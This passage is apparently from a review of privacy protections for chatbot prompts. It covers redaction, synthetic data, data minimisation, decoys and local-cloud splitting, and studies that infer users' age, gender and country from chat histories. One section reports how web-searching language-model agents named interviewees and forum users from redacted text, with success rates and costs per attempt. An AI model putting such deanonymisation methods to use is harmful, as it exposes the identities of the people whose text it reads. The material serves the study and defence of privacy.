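The three claims alone reveal about 20% of a MedQA record, which serves as a base rate. The residual risk after redaction is (0.74 − 0.20) ÷ (0.85 − 0.20), or about 0.83. Adversarial anonymisation leaves a much lower risk, about 0.42, even though illness isn't among the eight attributes it targets.

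On WildChat, the three claims reveal about 35%, because a conversation usually has a single theme. The residual risk there is about 0.78 after redaction and 0.38 after adversarial anonymisation.

### Replacing real records with synthetic ones

A company that wants to share its logs can instead train a model on them and release only new records that the model generates. Xin and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

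Without DP, the model can repeat what it read. The synthetic MedQA records still revealed 48% of the originals' information, about as much as adversarial anonymisation left. The synthetic WildChat conversations revealed only 17%, less than the attacker's three claims did, so the attacker would have done better without the conversations. The difference is probably due to the instructions, since the researchers gave the model each MedQA exam question with its answer and had it describe a suitable patient, but gave it no topic for WildChat. Knowing the answer may also have inflated the exam score of 61%, because the model could make the patient fit the answer.

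Training with DP caps how much any one record can change the model and adds noise to each change, so the finished records can depend only slightly on any one person's data. In these tests, leakage fell below what the three claims alone reveal, but the records lost most of their value. With these records, the model scored 42% on the exam, slightly below the 44% it scored with no patient description. One record at ε = 3 described a man in good general health with no abnormalities, then reported tenderness throughout his back and limbs and a mass in his abdomen. On WildChat, the text's coherence rating fell from 3.28 out of 5 without DP to 1.86 at ε = 1,024 and 1.63 at ε = 3.

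The MedQA results hardly changed between ε = 3 and ε = 1,024, even though ε = 1,024 gives almost no privacy guarantee. This suggests that much of the performance loss came from this way of training a small model rather than from the strictness of the guarantee. Xin and colleagues say that better DP methods may lose less performance.

### What the 74% includes

The 74% figure sounds worse than it is because the score counts every claim equally. A normal lung examination counts as much as a history of drug use. The score also includes facts that must stay in the records for them to be useful, such as the diabetes in the Leeds message.

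MedQA's patients are also invented. Their descriptions are full of distinctive test results, and the simulated attacker may know some of them, though few acquaintances of a real patient would. After Azure redaction, attackers found the right record 62% of the time when they knew its first three claims, often the age, sex and main complaint, and 82% of the time when they knew its last three, often laboratory results. The test also assumes that the attacker knows the person is in the dataset.

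These points make the test harsh on redaction, but a good score doesn't prove that a method is safe. In a single run with newly chosen claims, the researchers replaced Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o, and the inferable share after redaction rose from 74% to 82%. An attacker might also know more than three facts or use a better search program.

### Putting a name to a text

In 2026, several groups tested a more direct attack, in which a language model with web search reads a text and tries to name the person behind it. Many of them used interviews that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had redacted and published. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases identified the interviewee. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) named 9 of 33 scientists, as far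 as they could check by hand.

Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users weren't trying to hide their identities, so the agent would probably name a smaller share of people who are.

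*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, a 2026 study, tests whether agents also work out identities during ordinary analysis, when nobody has asked them to.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared defences on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. Depending on the attacking model, agents still identified 26 to 40 of the interviewees after Presidio's redaction and 10 to 12 after adversarial anonymisation. The researchers' own method, AURA, reduced this to between 0 and 7. It uses a web-searching model to list the details that could identify the interviewee, hides the passages that reveal them, writes several replacements for those passages only, and keeps the version that reveals least. The edited interviews retained 72% to 76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve.

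The attackers in that test included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have overtaken. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested stronger ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. They had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. The best attackers identified about 48% of these people. Without web search, Kimi K3 and two other downloadable models identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

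Wen and Li then compared ways of protecting the text on 143 interviews whose subject at least one attacker had already named:

| Protection | Named by the average attacker | Named by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 97% |
| Presidio redaction | 62% | 85% |
| Presidio redaction and paraphrasing | 46% | 65% |
| Deleting passages that helped attackers | 35% | 55% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34% | 57% |

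A small model trained on records of successful attacks chose which passages to delete. It removed only 2.6% of the characters, so most of the gain came from choosing the right passages. Some attackers noticed that false details contradicted the rest of the interview, dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

The interviewees had all introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. A nurse in Leeds with no website would be much harder to find through a web search. But the nurse's employer has staff records with ages, pay bands and shift patterns, and could compare them with a leaked log.

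## How much can be withheld before answers get worse

A user who withheld everything would defeat every attack in the previous section but get no answer. A useful technique removes the details the answer doesn't need and leaves the rest. To find out how much can be removed, researchers take details out of real prompts, give the edited prompts to a chatbot and check whether the answers are still good enough. The results depend heavily on how they score the answers.

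### Three ways to score an answer

The simplest way to measure the effect of withholding details is to ask questions with known answers, such as medical exam questions, and count how often the chatbot still gets them right, so nobody has to judge the quality of the answers. But a multiple-choice question checks only one fact, and the chatbot may remember the question from its training or guess the answer from the options. The method also doesn't work for most of what people ask chatbots, including the Leeds question about night shifts, because those questions have no answer key.

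For those, researchers usually have a language model compare the answer to the protected prompt with the answer to the original. The model may give a pass or fail, or it may list the claims in the original answer and look for each one in the new answer. Either way, the original answer is the standard, so a mistake that appears in both goes unnoticed. Checking claims can also miss new mistakes, because an answer that repeated all the original advice and added a dangerous insulin dose would lose no marks. Answers also vary by chance. When Yang and Iqbal tested prompts with no protection, the answers scored only 0.90 out of 1 against the originals.

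People can rate the answers directly, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use human ratings to check the model judge. In *PAPILLON*, Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) paid people to compare 50 pairs of answers to real ChatGPT prompts. The model judge had rated the first answer at least as good as the second in 26 pairs and worse in 24. The human raters agreed with 17 of the verdicts in each group, or about two-thirds overall. However, paid raters don't know the user's circumstances and may not be able to tell whether medical advice is right.

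### Finding the least a user needs to send

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, turn data minimisation into an optimisation problem:

**maximise privacy(protected prompt), subject to utility(final answer) ≥ γ**

The final answer is the chatbot's reply after software has put back any details it can, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality for that answer. The method fixes this minimum first, so it withholds nothing if every detail is needed to reach it. Differential privacy instead fixes the level of privacy and lets the quality vary.

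The software can keep, abstract or redact each detail. A message with ten details therefore has 3^10, or 59,049, possible versions. Zhou and colleagues' search avoids trying them all:

1. The software redacts each detail by itself, then abstracts it by itself, leaving the others alone. If the answer is inadequate both times, it freezes that detail and always keeps it.
2. It then applies to every other detail the strongest change that passed, all at once.
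3. It sends this version to the chatbot and checks the answer. If the answer is adequate, the search stops.
4. If not, the software makes several new versions, each with one detail relaxed by one step, from redacted to abstracted or from abstracted to kept. It tries the most private version it has not yet tested, and repeats steps 3 and 4 as needed.

A small model decides which of two versions is more private. It agreed with human raters on 71% of test pairs. At least 80% of the raters agreed with each other on fewer than half of the pairs, and on those the model agreed with them 89% of the time. Which version counts as "most private" therefore depends partly on whose idea of privacy the model has learned.

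### The search on the Leeds message

Suppose the software finds five details in the Leeds message: the age, pay band, city, diagnosis and night shifts. It freezes the diagnosis, because neither "[HEALTH]" nor "a medical condition" would produce advice about insulin. Redacting the night shifts also fails, but "irregular hours" is good enough. It can redact any one of the other three without harming the answer. The first full version is then:

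> I'm [AGE], on [PAY] in [CITY], newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes. How should I eat around irregular hours on the ward?

This could fail even though each change passed by itself. Without the pay band and the night shifts, the user might be a patient, and the chatbot might explain how to cope with hospital mealtimes. The search would then relax one detail at a time, perhaps like this:

| Version | Age | Pay band | City | Shifts | Answer |
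|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | redacted | redacted | redacted | "irregular hours" | inadequate |
| 2 | redacted | redacted | "a city in England" | "irregular hours" | inadequate |
| 3 | "in my thirties" | redacted | redacted | "irregular hours" | inadequate |
| 4 | redacted | redacted | redacted | "night shifts" | adequate |

The search stops at the fourth version, which hides the age, pay band and city. An attacker can no longer look up the user's exact pay range, but "ward" and "night shifts" still suggest that the user is a nurse. The software left "ward" unchanged because it looks for stated personal facts rather than clues to unstated ones.

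### How much the search could remove

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on 176 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share, and 139 from WildChat. Each contained at least three kinds of personal detail. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows what happened to the details with six of the nine chatbots tested:

| Model answering | Redacted | Abstracted | Kept |
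|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| EXAONE Deep, 32 billion parameters | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Stronger models generally needed fewer details, although the EXAONE model needed more than a Qwen model that was less than a quarter of its size. The general pattern helps privacy because the strongest models mostly run on providers' computers, while the smallest can run on the user's own device.

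With GPT-5 answering the ShareGPT prompts, the search redacted 94% of names, 91% of ages, 88% of occupations, 88% of health details and 69% of locations. The health figure covers only 49 details, and the software could restore any that the answer merely repeated, so it doesn't mean that the Leeds user could leave out the diagnosis.

The search removed even more from 108 medical exam questions and 110 legal ones, which GPT-5 could answer with hardly any of the details. It still chose the right medical answers after the software had redacted 95% of the health details and every patient's age and sex, though a doctor could not diagnose a patient from what was left. GPT-5 may have seen the questions during training, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, or it may have worked out the answers from the options. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much a real patient could withhold.

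The results for ordinary prompts may also be too optimistic. The search tries many versions and stops at the first one the judge passes, so the judge's mistakes are likely to inflate the results. If the judge wrongly passed 5% of inadequate answers, a search that tried ten inadequate versions would have about a 40% chance of stopping at one of them.

The privacy test used two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to guess the hidden details. On WildChat, their success rate fell from 85% to 8% for occupations and from 90% to 2% for locations. But both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. A guess also had to match the user's original wording, so "hospital worker" would probably have counted as a miss if the user had written "nurse".

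The search can only measure how much a user could have left out. It can't protect a live conversation, because it first has to send the original message to the chatbot to get an answer for comparison. The step that detected the details also used GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's computers.

### Models overestimate what they need

A practical tool has to decide what to hide before sending anything. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked models to choose whether to keep, abstract or redact each detail, and compared their choices with what the search had found for GPT-5. Most choices revealed more than necessary. Several models abstracted details they could have redacted, even though they had been told that redaction protects more. On the medical questions, GPT-4.1 redacted almost nothing and abstracted 98% of the details. GPT-5 redacted 55%, whereas the search redacted 96%.

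Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 97% of the health details in the medical questions. This counts as oversharing in the test, but anyone describing symptoms to a doctor would do the same. The ordinary prompts give a fairer comparison because GPT-5 may have answered the medical questions from memory. Oversharing was the main problem with the ordinary prompts too, but in some cases a model hid more than the search had and the answer still passed, so the search doesn't always find the least information a passing answer needs.

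### Adding decoys

Minimisation can't hide the subject of the question. PromptPET, Yang and Iqbal's system, can keep the real detail and put a false one beside it, so that the provider doesn't know which to believe. It aims to disrupt the kind of advertising profile that still gained 1.93 labels per message after PII redaction. For the Leeds user, it might send:

> How should I eat around night shifts if I have [condition]? Answer separately for A) type 1 diabetes and B) coeliac disease.

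When the reply arrives, a simple program on the user's device deletes the part about coeliac disease. In tests, this step recovered the right answer 97.6% of the time.

PromptPET uses a local model, Gemma 3 12B, to find sensitive details, match each to one of 656 types in the advertising industry's standard list, and score how much it matters to the answer. The software then redacts the detail, makes it more general, replaces it with a false one or adds a decoy. Redacting the details scored as most important changed the answers almost five times as much as redacting the same number of low-scoring ones.

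PromptPET chooses among the actions using rules that a language model wrote and revised over 20 rounds. In each round, the software tested the rules on sample messages and scored them, weighting privacy and utility equally and deducting a little for length. The model then received feedback on which rules had performed badly and proposed a new set. One of the 21 final rules redacts passwords in pasted computer code. Another abstracts the name of a programming language when the question is about something more specific. If no other rule applies, PromptPET adds a decoy.

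Yang and Iqbal tested the system on the first messages of 2,182 WildChat conversations, with GPT-4.1 as both the chatbot and the profiler. They scored privacy and utility from 0 to 1 and counted a message as a success if both scores were above 0.5.

| Protection | Privacy | Utility | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.90 | 21.1% |
| Redaction | 0.59 | 0.63 | 39.4% |
| Replacement | 0.62 | 0.67 | 41.9% |
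| Abstraction | 0.70 | 0.65 | 51.2% |
| Decoys | 0.77 | 0.76 | 73.7% |
| PromptPET's learned rules | 0.78 | 0.75 | 73.8% |

The learned rules did no better than decoys alone, which is unsurprising because they chose decoys for 85% of the details. The rules did much better than Zhou and colleagues' method of asking a model directly what to hide, which reached a privacy score of only about 0.30. PromptPET added a median of 11.6 seconds to each message, compared with the 4.7 seconds the chatbot itself took.

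In 17.5% of messages, the answer stayed useful but the profiler could still infer the user's profile. PromptPET had altered an average of three details in each, so the profiler must have used the remaining context.

### Why decoys score so well

Part of the decoys' advantage comes from how Yang and Iqbal measure privacy. They compare each true label in the user's profile with the related labels that the profiler draws from the protected message. A related label scores 1 if it is identical to the true one and −1 if it is as different as its category allows. The exposure of the true label is the average of these scores, or 0 if the average is negative, and:

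**privacy = 1 − average exposure over all true labels**

Suppose the profiler notes both "diabetes", which scores 1, and a very different illness, which scores −1. The average is 0, so the diagnosis counts as perfectly private even though it is still in the profile. An attacker who knew one was a decoy and picked between the two illnesses at random would be right half the time. If a blind guess is right 5% of the time and the raw message always reveals the diagnosis, the residual inference risk is (0.50 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 0.47.

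Nine decoys would reduce that risk to about 0.05, but the chatbot would have to write ten answers. No number of decoys would work if another part of the message mentioned insulin. Decoys also wouldn't protect the user from an insurer that turned away anyone with a possible diagnosis, since it wouldn't need to know which illness was real.

Yang and Iqbal exclude an observer who compares many prompts from the same account. Of the four actions, decoys are the most vulnerable to such an observer, because the real detail stays in every message while the false ones change. If one message mentions diabetes and coeliac disease and the next mentions diabetes and asthma, the user probably has diabetes. With 20 equally likely decoys, the two messages would contain different ones 95% of the time, revealing the real illness. Redaction doesn't have this weakness because it removes the detail. The software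 could reuse the same decoy, but it would have to maintain a consistent false medical history.

### Dividing the work between two models

Li and colleagues' system, Papillon, has a local model ask the cloud model for help without forwarding the user's message:

1. The local model reads the message and writes a new prompt without the personal details.
2. The cloud model answers the new prompt.
3. The local model combines that answer with the original message to write the final reply.

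The researchers tested it on 237 WildChat messages, mostly about job applications, business and finance, or emails. The local model was Llama 3.1 8B and the cloud model was GPT-4o mini. They used a model to judge whether each reply was at least as good as ChatGPT's original reply.

| Method | At least as good as the original | Personal details sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with the full message | 88.2% | 100% |
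| Papillon | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 81.5% | none |
| GPT-4o mini with a redacted message | 77.2% | none |

Papillon did much better than redaction, but so did the local model alone, which sent nothing to the cloud. Papillon's advantage over the local model was four percentage points, or about ten messages, and the judge's ratings matched people's only two-thirds of the time. The choice of cloud model also made little difference to Papillon's scores, which ranged from 83.8% to 87.4% across four cloud models. When the same models answered the full messages directly, their scores ranged from 64.3% to 91.0%. The quality of Papillon's answers evidently depended mostly on the local model. Papillon would be more worthwhile for questions that the local model can't answer well.

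Papillon also requires a reasonably capable local model. With a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, it sent 39% of the personal details to the cloud model, and only 58% of its replies were good enough. More capable models also sometimes wrote the wrong prompt. In one case, a user wanted an email rewritten, but the local model sent the cloud model a question about cheap ways to travel. Papillon is poorly suited to translation because the cloud model can't translate text it hasn't received. This may explain Papillon's low score in the comparison with Preempt.

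The 7.5% covers only explicit details such as names and employers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions and sexual preferences are also private but harder to extract.

### Letting the user's purpose decide

The same detail can be essential to one request and irrelevant to another. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this on 384 prompts that each contained exactly five sensitive statements. They removed one statement at a time, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer, and scored the answers with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. When the user wanted a task carried out, removing information about relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points, while removing health information raised it by 0.19. In personal conversations, removing health information lowered the score by 5.78 points.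 These points have no natural unit, so the changes are more informative compared with each other than on their own.

Replacing a detail with a false one often made answers worse than removing it did. Replacing health information in tasks lowered the score by about 14 points, while removing it made almost no difference. A false illness leads to advice for the wrong condition, as in the earlier asthma example. False details worked slightly better than removal in a few cases, such as financial problems, where an invented figure lets the chatbot show how to do the calculation.

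Liu and colleagues also removed statements in pairs and calculated:

**interaction = change from removing both − (change from removing A + change from removing B)**

A positive interaction means that the two statements are more useful together than separately, not that they overlap, as the paper claims. Suppose "band 6" and "ward" both reveal that the user works in a hospital. Removing either might not lower the answer's score, because the other remains, while removing both might lower it by 10 points. The interaction is then 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. If the two details were useful only together, removing either one might lower the score by 10 points, and removing both would lower it by the same amount. The interaction would then be 10 + 10 − 10 = +10.

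Their protection tool, Veilmind-4B, follows guidance based partly on this mistaken reading. It is a small model that runs on the user's device, decides whether to keep, remove or replace each statement based on the user's purpose, and restores details in the reply. On 200 test prompts, the mode that prioritises good answers matched or beat the original answer 86.8% of the time. The mode that prioritises privacy still sent 40.5% of the sensitive statements. These results come from different modes, so users can't get both at once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced Veilmind's training examples and also judged the answers, so it may have favoured a model that had learned from it.

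Papillon sent only slightly less than 40.5% in the same test, compared with 7.5% in its own test. Most of the difference is probably because Liu and colleagues' test also counts statements about topics like health and beliefs.

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, apply a similar idea to adversarial anonymisation. Their method, IntentAnony, identifies the writer's purpose and limits how much the text may reveal about each attribute. In a post asking for sympathy after a redundancy, it might keep the job loss but blur clues to the writer's city. On SynthPAI, IntentAnony reduced an attacker's accuracy from 0.607 to 0.410. Ordinary adversarial anonymisation reduced it further, to 0.334, but preserved less of the meaning, scoring 0.847 compared with IntentAnony's 0.981. Shen and colleagues scored the rewritten comments, not a chatbot's answers to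 them, so the higher score doesn't show that users would get better answers.

### Can one tool suit every user?

Ganesh, More and colleagues argue in *A Unified Framework for Prompt Privacy is Elusive and Misleading* that no single approach can meet all five of the requirements they list for prompt privacy: guaranteed protection, good answers, low computing needs, suitability for many subjects, and ease of use. They see two conflicts among these requirements that better engineering won't remove.

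Privacy methods with mathematical proofs have to protect more than necessary. The proofs apply to the numbers that represent words inside a model, but private information lies in the meaning of the words, and the two don't match exactly. As a result, differential privacy makes answers worse, and cryptography, which lets a model compute on encrypted text, takes a great deal of computing time. Redaction has neither drawback, but it doesn't guarantee any privacy.

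The second conflict is between flexibility and ease of use. A diagnosis may be fine to share with a doctor but not with an advertiser, and a tool used for medicine, law and casual email has to allow for such differences. Ganesh and colleagues argue that users would need considerable knowledge of privacy to manage such a tool.

Three imaginary users illustrate the argument. Tao wants help with casual emails and cares most about speed and accuracy, so redaction may be enough. Avery is planning for a marathon, will check the advice and wants to avoid targeted advertising, so differential privacy might suit. Sasha's company handles confidential documents and can accept high costs but not mistakes. Cryptography would suit the company best but is still too slow for large models.

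The argument doesn't prove impossibility. Strong differential privacy does conflict with specific answers for mathematical reasons, as the earlier example with 1,000 possible questions showed. But the objection to cryptography is its overhead, which could fall. Ganesh and colleagues also don't examine sealed computing, which protects the message without changing its text.

The second conflict depends on how well software can assess the situation without the user's help. PromptPET attempts this, but its learned rules performed only as well as the best single action. Veilmind takes the user's purpose into account but still requires the user to choose between privacy and better answers. A tool could probably choose among techniques automatically, but it would still need information about whom the user wants to hide from and how much worse an answer the user will accept.

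Ganesh and colleagues recommend testing each technique for a particular use. For Avery, that would mean checking whether differential privacy prevents targeted advertising, which can't be determined from the technique's mathematical definition.

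## What real conversations reveal after redaction

Most experiments so far have tested protections on one message or comment at a time, but people use chatbots for months or years. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined ChatGPT histories in which the median user had written 427 messages and a quarter had written more than 1,200. An observer with such a history can combine clues from all of it.

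Real histories also mix languages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026; not the Roy Chowdhury who worked on Preempt) describes how these histories were collected. Indian users held 89% of their conversations in English when they wanted a task done, but 69% when they were sharing feelings or reflections. A redaction tool that works only in English would miss many of the more personal conversations.

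One of the researchers also read 400 of the more personal conversations in full. Nearly all contained a request, and the personal details were usually what the request was about, so data minimisation would have to leave those details in. For example, one user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does.

### How much people disclose

Researchers built the WildChat dataset by offering free, anonymous access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the conversations. They removed PII with Presidio before releasing the data. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) ran Microsoft's Azure detector on 5,000 of the English conversations, one per internet address, and still found PII in more than 70%. Many of the hits were names in stories, which may be fictional, but others were real email addresses and one was a real passport number. Almost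 15% of the conversations touched on sensitive topics that PII tools don't look for. For example, the detector found nothing in a question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. WildChat probably contains more of this material than ordinary chatbot logs, because some people may have used the service to hide what they were doing from OpenAI.

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot that users had made public by creating links to them. Search engines and web archives had picked up many of these links. In August 2025 the researchers collected 102,627 conversations, analysed the 100,342 that were usable, and kept only the users' own messages. They first used pattern matching to replace details such as email addresses and card numbers with coded placeholders. They then used a language model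 on their own computer to look for other disclosures, such as a health problem or an employer. The model flagged 8.1% of the conversations. Locations made up 39% of the disclosures, and health less than 4%.

The researchers call 8.1% a lower bound because people had considered these conversations suitable for sharing. The detector also missed many disclosures. When three experts checked 200 conversations, they found disclosures in 31 of the 117 it had not flagged. If that share held for every unflagged conversation, the true rate would be about 31%. The 200 were not a simple random sample, so this estimate is rough.

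Of the 2,036 longest conversations, 20% contained a disclosure, and 60% of those disclosures came in the last quarter of the user's messages. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may become less careful as a conversation goes on, or may have to give more specific details as they work through a problem. A long conversation also gives the detector more chances to flag something, rightly or wrongly.

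Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected the donated histories by paying 1,252 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to upload everything they had written to the chatbot. They recruited the users through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. Two-thirds of the users were men, most were under 36, and people with a lot to hide may not have volunteered. Zaman and Garimella used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to search all 1.24 million of the users' messages for personal information.

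| Conversations | How researchers got them | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users agreed to publication in return for free access | Any PII, including names in stories | Over 70% of conversations |
| Shared links | Users had made the conversations public | Personal details, except religion, politics and sexual orientation | 8.1% of conversations |
| Donated histories | Users uploaded everything for a fee | Anything personal, including habits and moods | 34.5% of messages |
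| Donated histories | As above, without the least active users | Health information | 21.3% of conversations |

These rates can't be compared directly, because the researchers counted different things. Zaman and Garimella told the model to assume that users are asking about themselves unless they clearly say otherwise. A remark about blocking adverts in a web browser counted as personal, for example. Zaman and Hoque, who produced the health figure, used a similar rule for symptoms and medicines. Both figures therefore probably include questions asked about other people or out of curiosity.

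Of the messages that Zaman and Garimella's model flagged, 25% were about jobs or education and 19% were about habits. Only 1.5% stated an age and 0.3% a gender. The median user disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history, and disclosures then continued at a fairly steady rate.

### Guessing attributes from whole histories

Zaman and Garimella next ran the attribute-guessing test on 1,057 of these users, all of whom had more than ten messages. They removed messages in which users described themselves, then asked Llama to guess each user's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. Llama could name any country. They checked its guesses against what users had reported about themselves, which makes this a better test than the Reddit study, where other readers supplied the labels.

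They report weighted F1, the average of each group's F1 score weighted by group size. The table also gives plain accuracy and, in brackets, the score for always choosing the most common answer.

| Attribute | F1, always the most common answer | F1, conventional classifier | F1, Llama | Accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 81% (43%) |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 76% (66%) |
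| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 52% (40%) |

The conventional classifier relied on word counts, writing style and topics, and the researchers trained it on other users from the same group. Llama had no such training but still did much better on country, though hardly any better on age. Its F1 of 0.76 for gender is also less impressive than it looks, because always answering "male" would have been right for 66% of users.

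Current models would probably do better than Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024. When the researchers compared models on 100 examples, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama inferred the user's country correctly 68% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so 83% of the time.

Another test covered 212 of the Indian users, who had also donated their Google and YouTube histories. Llama predicted age, education and voting preference best from the ChatGPT logs, and gender, religion and income best from searches. For religion, the F1 score was 0.83 from YouTube searches and 0.71 from ChatGPT. Zaman and Garimella didn't combine the sources, but a company that runs both a chatbot and a search engine could, and it would still have the searches if only the chatbot messages were protected.

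### What the filter left in

These results often have less to do with redaction than they first appear to. In the introduction, Zaman and Garimella write that they used named entity recognition to remove named entities, which would include places. In the methods section, however, they write that they ran it only on English messages, as part of the disclosure count, and used a different filter to choose which messages to remove before the guessing test. That filter was Llama itself, instructed to flag messages in which users state their own age, gender, family role, religion or background. It would probably have let through a question like "Which clinics in Lagos are open on Sunday?", which states none of these.

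The other two papers on the same donations don't settle whether places were removed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a program on the donor's device that removed names, email addresses and "other direct identifiers", but they don't mention places. Zaman and Hoque write that software replaced names and locations with placeholders, but they also report that 8.6% of the conversations with health information named a particular hospital, clinic or doctor, so even if the software was supposed to remove places, it evidently missed some.

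The filter may also have missed some self-descriptions, and a single miss could reveal the answer. It checked messages one at a time, while the attacker processed them together, which may have given the attacker an advantage even though both used the same model. Zaman and Garimella argue that using the same model for both gives the attacker no advantage.

Language is another strong clue. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that between 76% and 85% of the Brazilians' conversations were in Portuguese, depending on what the user wanted. None of the other three countries is Portuguese-speaking, so a model could identify most of the Brazilians' conversations by language alone. Redaction would hide this only if the software translated every message.

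Portuguese doesn't explain the whole result. Without the Brazilians, Llama's accuracy on country is still 81%, compared with 54% for always answering "India". The model must have found clues in the other users' messages, but some of those clues could have been place names.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title implies. A model can often infer someone's country, and sometimes their gender, after software has removed contact details and most explicit self-descriptions. The study doesn't establish how well the model would do if every place name were removed. Zaman and Garimella also didn't run the same test on unfiltered histories, so we can't tell how much the filter helped or calculate the residual inference risk.

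### When the inference is wrong

Accuracy varied widely between groups of users, which the average scores don't show. Llama correctly inferred the gender of 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. For most of the other women it got wrong, it gave no usable answer. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

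Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions: technical questions come from men, technically skilled people are Western, people fluent in English are American, and people interested in modern things are young. A model's explanation doesn't always reflect what led to its answer, but these assumptions fit the errors. For instance, the model put users over 45 who discussed 3D-modelling software in a younger age bracket.

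The paper overstates one of these patterns. Its introduction claims that the model misidentified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis as American or British. That would be about 140 people, but the model labeled only 113 users across all four countries as American or British. Judging by the precision figures, it also misidentified about 60 people from the other three countries as Indian.

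The residual-risk formula counts a wrong guess as successful protection, but a wrong guess can still harm the user. If an advertiser's software infers that a female engineer is a man, it may show her different job adverts, and she can't correct the guess because she never sees it. Zaman and Garimella warn that such guesses could influence who receives offers of credit, work or housing, though they didn't measure these effects.

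Redaction may cause some of these errors. A programmer who writes "as a mother" has told the model her gender. If a filter removes that message, the model has only her questions about code and may assume that a programmer is a man. A test on the unfiltered histories would have shown how often this happens.

### How clues add up

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a user is a nurse. The user then mentions being tired after a late shift, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. The attacker's estimate rises only to about 12%, so a tool that checks messages one at a time would be unlikely to intervene.

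Twenty independent clues of the same strength would multiply the odds by 1.2^20, or about 38, bringing them to 38 to 9 and the estimate to 81%. The tool could approve each of the twenty messages and still fail to protect the user.

Real clues overlap, though. Someone who has already complained about late shifts reveals little more by complaining again. If the twenty clues carried as much information as five independent ones, the attacker's estimate would rise to just 22%.

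Zaman and Garimella's results suggest a great deal of overlap. They had Llama guess from the first 5% of each history, which is about 21 messages for the median user, and then from longer and longer portions. This was its accuracy:

| Attribute | Most common answer | First 5% | First 25% | First 50% | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 59% | 75% | 78% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 73% | 75% | 76% | 76% |
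| Age bracket | 40% | 43% | 49% | 52% | 52% |

The model's guesses about gender barely improved after the first 5%. For country, about three-quarters of the final gain over the baseline came within the first 5% when measured by weighted F1, but only about two-fifths when measured by accuracy. The paper also reports that the median user's country and gender became clear within the first 5%, but that figure excludes everyone the model never identified correctly.

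More text sometimes made the guesses worse. Accuracy for Brazilians fell from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it, a drop that Zaman and Garimella don't explain. For women, accuracy stayed at about 50% however much text the model was given. If the model treats every question about code as evidence that the user is a man, more such questions won't correct the mistake.

Accumulated messages are more dangerous when each reveals a different fact. The Leeds user might mention an age in January, a ward in March and diabetes in May. If three unrelated facts are each true of one person in 50, all three are true of only one in 125,000. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella decided not to publish the donated conversations for this reason. They consider these histories riskier than WildChat's single sessions, because a combination of life events over several years can identify someone even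 without a name.

To protect against this, software would have to keep track of what it has already let through. *CAMP* (2026) proposes a masking system for long conversations that accounts for how disclosures combine across messages. This record would be a sensitive profile of the user, so it would have to stay on the user's device. Tracking would also have to start early, because someone who installs a privacy tool after a year of unprotected use has probably already revealed their country and gender to the provider. The tool could still hide a new illness or a change of job.

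### Assistants that remember

An assistant with memory condenses months of conversation into a short list of facts about the user. Anyone who obtains the list has less need to search hundreds of messages for clues.

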